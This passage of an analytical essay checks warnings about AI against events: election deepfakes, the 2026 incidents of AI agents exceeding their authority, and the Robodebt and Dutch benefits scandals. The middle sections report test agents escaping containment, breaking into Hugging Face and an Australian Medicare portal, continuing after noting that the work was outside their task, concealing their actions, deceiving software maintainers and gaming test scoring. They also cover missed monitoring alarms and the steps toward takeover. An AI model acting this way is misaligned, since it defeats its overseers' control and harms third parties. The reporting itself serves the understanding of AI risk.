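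The two men were judging their own prediction, but the Turing Institute, which had given one of the warnings, came to much the same view. A list of known fakes leaves out any that nobody detected. But a fake that swung a national election would have had to reach many people, and journalists and the losing side would have had good reason to examine it.

PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* adds that AI did not drive two of the main false stories in the last weeks of the American campaign. People used ordinary words to spread these stories, which were about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief.

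Some harm occurred that a forecast about election results doesn't cover. People made fake pornography of female British politicians, many of whom told reporters that it distressed them. The warnings may also have done some damage. Stockwell describes a British candidate whose profile picture looked edited, which led people to claim that he did not exist and to abuse him online. Stockwell attributes this partly to constant exaggeration about AI and elections. That claim was one of the rumours that prompted Green's essay on fictional candidates.

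### The American midterms of November 2026

The warnings returned before the 2026 US midterms. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026 and again in October. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, reports that the chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even their own. The Atlantic called similar test results "ominous". The passage quoted in Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026) begins with AI agents escaping from their test environments that summer, but a hacking agent is a very different problem from a faked picture of a man stuffing ballots.

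Campaigns used far more AI than before. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, counted close to 300 AI-generated ads and more than $187 million in spending on them, up from about $50,000 in 2024. KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that over 90 percent of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. The Democrats won by a landslide, as many polls had predicted. Abdul El-Sayed won in Michigan despite an AI-generated video of him laughing at cards celebrating the September 11 attacks, and James Talarico won in Texas despite one of him defacing a Bible.

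Spending rose more than 3,700-fold with no visible effect on the result, which is stronger evidence than anything from 2024. This doesn't prove that the advertisements had no effect, because El-Sayed might have won by more without them. To find out, researchers would have to compare similar voters who did and did not see them. Many of the advertisements weren't designed to fool anyone. One showed El-Sayed and three other left-wing politicians hiding inside a Trojan horse with a banner that denied they were communists. A programmer in Dallas told the reporter that all he remembered about an AI advertisement was thinking it was clearly fake.

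Foreign governments had little more success. Three groups of accounts linked to China drew most of their attention from one another, and an Iranian operation published about 100 articles under the names of invented journalists, mostly about relations between Iran and the United States. Reporters found no sign that anyone had hacked voting systems or altered the count. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher in Singapore, told CNA that the larger danger was a slow loss of trust in institutions, which election results cannot measure. He may be right, but a warning about trust is much harder to refute than one about votes, and switching to the warning about trust after the votes have been counted would be unfair to the sceptics.

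Some strategists have already postponed the forecast. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican in Texas, told KPBS that by 2028 nobody will be able to distinguish an AI advertisement from a real one. Kapoor and Narayanan list similar warnings from 2019, 2020 and 2023, as well as a 1912 bill that would have made it a crime to edit a person's photograph without consent. The technology keeps improving, so the latest forecast could be correct, but forecasters who have been wrong several times should explain what will be different besides image quality.

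### AI agents that exceeded their authority

The predictions that AI systems would act without permission were much more accurate. In the summer of 2026, several companies and a government institute found that AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, had accessed external systems without permission.

The largest case began in July, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards and meant to keep them cut off from the internet. Some of the models reached the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI linked it to its own models four days later. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models obtained limited private data and also entered parts of OpenAI's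 research systems.

Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 took part in the attack. Many had impossible tasks, and the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the test was scored. The records show that agents noted the activity was outside their task and continued anyway.

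In an earlier case, on June 19, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's staff had recorded the breach by August 12 but did not write to the agency responsible, Services Australia, until September 10, when they used an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Nobody there noticed the email until the next day, and it took nine days for the prime minister's office to hear of it.

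At a parliamentary hearing on October 6, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without that email. By then, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, and it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

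Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the same kind of behaviour in its own tests. Its *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs in late July, 17 of them by Anthropic's model Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive the maintainers of a public software project, and one of them refused its request. AISI found no resulting real-world harm. It also listed reasons for caution, including the small number of cases, the deliberately relaxed safeguards and its uncertainty about whether the agents' records showed any awareness that real people were involved.

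People had missed earlier signs. One team at OpenAI had seen agents communicating without permission in late May. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on duty decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). AISI admitted that it had judged open internet access acceptable for older models and had been too slow to reconsider as models improved.

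### "Rogue" agents in the press

The first reports were alarmed, and Newport collects some of their wording in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?* The Wall Street Journal called the attack "the stuff of cybersecurity nightmares", The Hill wrote that OpenAI's agents "went rogue", and AP joked that the director of the *Terminator* films had warned everyone. When AISI published its findings, Scientific American presented them as a continuation of the same story, under the headline *AI agents went rogue again*.

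OpenAI had supplied much of this framing. According to Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the national media mostly followed the company's press release, which presented its models as dangerous and the company as a responsible owner. Heidy Khlaaf, the former OpenAI safety engineer who wants claims about AI risk to be testable, argues in the AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test* that the word "rogue" lets OpenAI avoid responsibility and makes its products look extremely powerful, when basic engineering practice would have prevented the incident. Klonick (2026) argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that such self-serving hype steers regulators towards the wrong remedies. By October, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* (2026) was advising reporters on how to avoid making machines sound human.

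Some commentators described AI agents in far more human terms than "rogue". One account of the Hugging Face attack said that agents felt frustration, sacrificed themselves and died, and compared two of them to Philip of Macedon and Alexander the Great. The Korea Times' *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (2026) criticises this account for reading the agents' logs as a human drama.

The critics are right that the word leaves out the operator, as the headlines about Diella did. "OpenAI's test breaks into another company" would have been accurate. But Khlaaf's explanation is incomplete. A better barrier would have kept the agents in, but the weak barrier doesn't explain why they did things nobody had asked for once they were out. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, told NPR that the attack showed the highest level of autonomy yet seen from a language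 model in hacking, according to WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. The system could have been unusually capable even if OpenAI was careless with it.

The breach dominated headlines in Australia, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Reporters there could write about a person, because a named executive flew to Sydney to apologise and politicians could ask him who had known what. The American reports in July had little more than a company statement about software.

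### Which warnings the incidents support

Events best support Norbert Wiener's warning that a machine may finish its task before its owners know they should stop it. OpenAI could have switched its agents off at any moment in July, but it did not connect them with the attack until a week after the main intrusion. It took almost two months to notice the intrusion in Australia.

The incidents also support part of the argument that a system will seek power as a means to its other goals. Agents sought access and information that would help with a narrow task, and some tried to hide or disguise what they had done. AISI writes that such deception was until recently "largely theoretical". The incidents weaken the reply that engineers will build in the necessary limits, at least as a description of what they do now.

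Arthur Samuel could still claim that only what people had put into these machines came out of them. OpenAI found that training had rewarded some agents for probing the limits of their environment, so people had caused the behaviour even though nobody wanted it.

None of these incidents was a takeover. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the three investigators, who wrote that the Hugging Face attack "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She had seen the evidence firsthand, and her worry that later agents might hide better is reasonable. But there is no way to measure how close an attack came to a takeover, and the remaining steps include the hardest ones, such as keeping control after people have noticed and can cut the power. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing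 control* raises a philosopher's question about how much the incidents themselves support the stronger claim. They support it somewhat because they include several of the steps toward a takeover, but the later steps remain as uncertain as before.

A person or institution has political power when its decisions bind other people, which requires that officials carry them out, courts uphold them and citizens mostly comply. Unauthorised access, however extensive, is not power of this kind. The agent in the Medicare portal read statistics, but it could not change what a patient pays a doctor, and no Australian had to obey it.

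The distinction is weaker where an agency lets software make its decisions. Someone who gets into a system that calculates benefits, rather than a portal that provides statistics, could change what hundreds of thousands of people receive, and officials would routinely carry out the altered decisions. The danger from AI agents that exceed their authority therefore depends partly on how much authority governments have already given to computers.

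### Robodebt

Services Australia, then called the Department of Human Services, ran the Robodebt scheme from 2015 to 2019. The department had far more power over Australians than any AI agent did in 2026.

The scheme compared what welfare recipients had reported with their yearly income in tax records. Where it lacked fortnightly figures, the software divided the yearly income by 26 and assumed that the person had earned that amount every fortnight. For example, a woman might have earned A$2,000 a fortnight in the first half of a year, A$26,000 in total, and nothing in the second half, when she claimed unemployment benefit. The software would assume that she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden A$13,000 of income while unemployed. Recipients in this position had to prove otherwise, often with payslips from years before. The department had previously carried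 out about 20,000 reviews a year by hand, but under the scheme it started about 20,000 a week.

In 2021 the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported in July 2023. Catherine Holmes, the former judge who led it, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". She heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

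The commission also found that people had repeatedly warned the government. In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in another department advised that averaging income in this way might not be consistent with the law. In 2017 a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt, but the department neither appealed nor changed its practice. In 2018 an outside law firm gave similar advice, which officials left as a draft. The government stopped relying on averages only in November 2019, after its chief legal adviser told it they were not a lawful basis for a debt.

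Journalists covered Robodebt from the end of 2016, mostly through the stories of people who had received impossible demands. The government gave the media its own accounts, and Holmes found that the minister responsible, Alan Tudge, had abused his power by using recipients' information in the media to discourage criticism. The nickname "Robodebt" made the scheme famous but emphasized the automation, whereas the commission held ministers and senior officials responsible.

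### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, the tax office wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and made them repay years of childcare benefit. The authorities have since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. A parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

Software played a smaller part here than in Australia. From 2013 the tax office used a statistical model, trained on past cases, to give each application a risk score, and officials examined the applications with the highest scores. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that the office had used applicants' nationality in a discriminatory way, including as an indicator in this model. Officials did the worst damage afterwards by interpreting the law to mean that a parent who could not prove a small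 part of the costs had to repay everything, so a missing receipt for a few hundred euros could create a debt of many thousands. For years the highest administrative court agreed with them. The inquiry therefore blamed ministers, parliament and judges as well as the tax office.

There were clear warnings in this case too. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax office, advised that it had acted wrongly towards one group of parents and should compensate them, but her superiors did not follow the advice. In August the national ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families. From 2018 two reporters, at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL, kept reporting on the story with the help of a few members of parliament. Dutch coverage mostly presented it as a scandal about the tax office and the politicians in charge of it, while foreign reporters later presented it as a lesson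 about algorithms. The Dutch version seems closer to what the inquiry found. *Blind to People and the Law*, the 2024 report of a second inquiry, concluded that something similar could happen again.

Neither country needed advanced AI for this. Robodebt relied on simple division, and the Dutch model was primitive by the standards of 2026. In 1962 Johnson and Kobler had described the temptation to leave judgment and responsibility to computers, but their warning was too general to show a minister which scheme to stop. Palmen and the Australian lawyers could point to a specific scheme because they knew the law and had access to the file.

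A modern AI system would probably account for changes in people's income during the year, so it might make fewer crude mistakes. Officials would then trust it more, and people harmed by its mistakes would find it harder to get their complaints heard.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

The warnings about Robodebt are easy to check against events because nobody acted on them. When people do act on a warning and little goes wrong, it can mean that the danger was imaginary or that the precautions worked. The year 2000 computer problem is the usual example. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs and had few problems on the day, but countries that had spent much less also had few problems.

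Elections that pass without disruption from AI fakes are evidence against a pessimist's warnings, but the better the defences are, the weaker that evidence is. Suppose, using invented figures, that a pessimist gives AI fakes a 30 percent chance of disrupting an election if nobody takes precautions, a sceptic gives them 3 percent, and an observer thinks each equally likely to be right. After three undisrupted elections without precautions, the observer should lower the pessimist's chance of being right from 50 to about 27 percent. If precautions halved the danger, the observer should lower it only to about 39 percent. If precautions worked perfectly, the three elections would provide no evidence about who is right.

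Anyone whose prediction failed can say the event was prevented, so that claim needs its own evidence. The strongest evidence is an attempt that somebody stopped. AISI's case qualifies because a known person, the software maintainer, blocked a real attempt by refusing. Officials proposed a $6 million fine for the political consultant behind the fake Biden call and charged him with 13 felonies, and nobody repeated the tactic on that scale in 2024. That looks like deterrence, although a New Hampshire jury acquitted him in 2025, and other consultants may have thought the call didn't work.

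Comparing places or years with different defences also helps show whether those defences worked. The US government cut its election protection teams in 2025, while several AI companies set up election units. If the government's teams were the reason 2024 saw little disruption, 2026 should have been worse, and it doesn't seem to have been. The comparison is weak because the companies' units may have done the same job. Ahmed, the Singaporean researcher, told CNA that it was too early to say whether the safeguards had worked.

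A warning can also help to bring about what it predicts. OpenAI and AISI were testing models' hacking ability because people had warned that AI might become good at hacking, and they relaxed the safeguards to measure the danger fully. Most of the serious incidents happened during these tests. The Medicare breach did not, since that agent's task was to look up medical spending.

The record therefore seems a little unfair to successful warnings. When people heed a warning and the harm doesn't happen, it may be listed as a false alarm, though it could have become a famous prophecy if they had ignored it.

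| Warning | Date | Outcome | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI fakes will destabilise elections | January 2024 | No conclusive evidence that they changed a result in 2024 | Effects on trust, and fakes that nobody detected |
| AI fakes could disrupt the US midterms | October 2026 | Over $187 million of AI advertising, no visible effect on results | Nobody has compared voters who did and did not see them; some foreign activity may still come to light |
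| Machines may act before their owners know that they should intervene (Wiener) | 1960 | Supported by the Hugging Face and Medicare cases | Safeguards were reduced, and staff missed early signs |
| AI systems will seek access and resources as a means to other goals (Omohundro) | 2008 | Partly supported by the incidents of 2026 | How often it happens outside tests, and whether it extends beyond narrow tasks |
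| Machines will take control from people (Turing) | 1951 | Has not happened | Turing gave no date, and the incidents show only some of the steps |
| People will let computers replace judgment and responsibility (Johnson and Kobler) | 1962 | Supported by Robodebt and, less directly, the Dutch affair | How much of the harm was due to software and how much to policy |
| Averaging income may be unlawful (Australian government lawyers) | 2014 | Correct; unlawful claims against about 433,000 people | Little about the law; the full human cost is unknown |
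| The tax office has wronged parents and should compensate them (Palmen) | 2017 | Correct; a parliamentary inquiry confirmed the injustice in 2020 | How many parents the risk model itself singled out |
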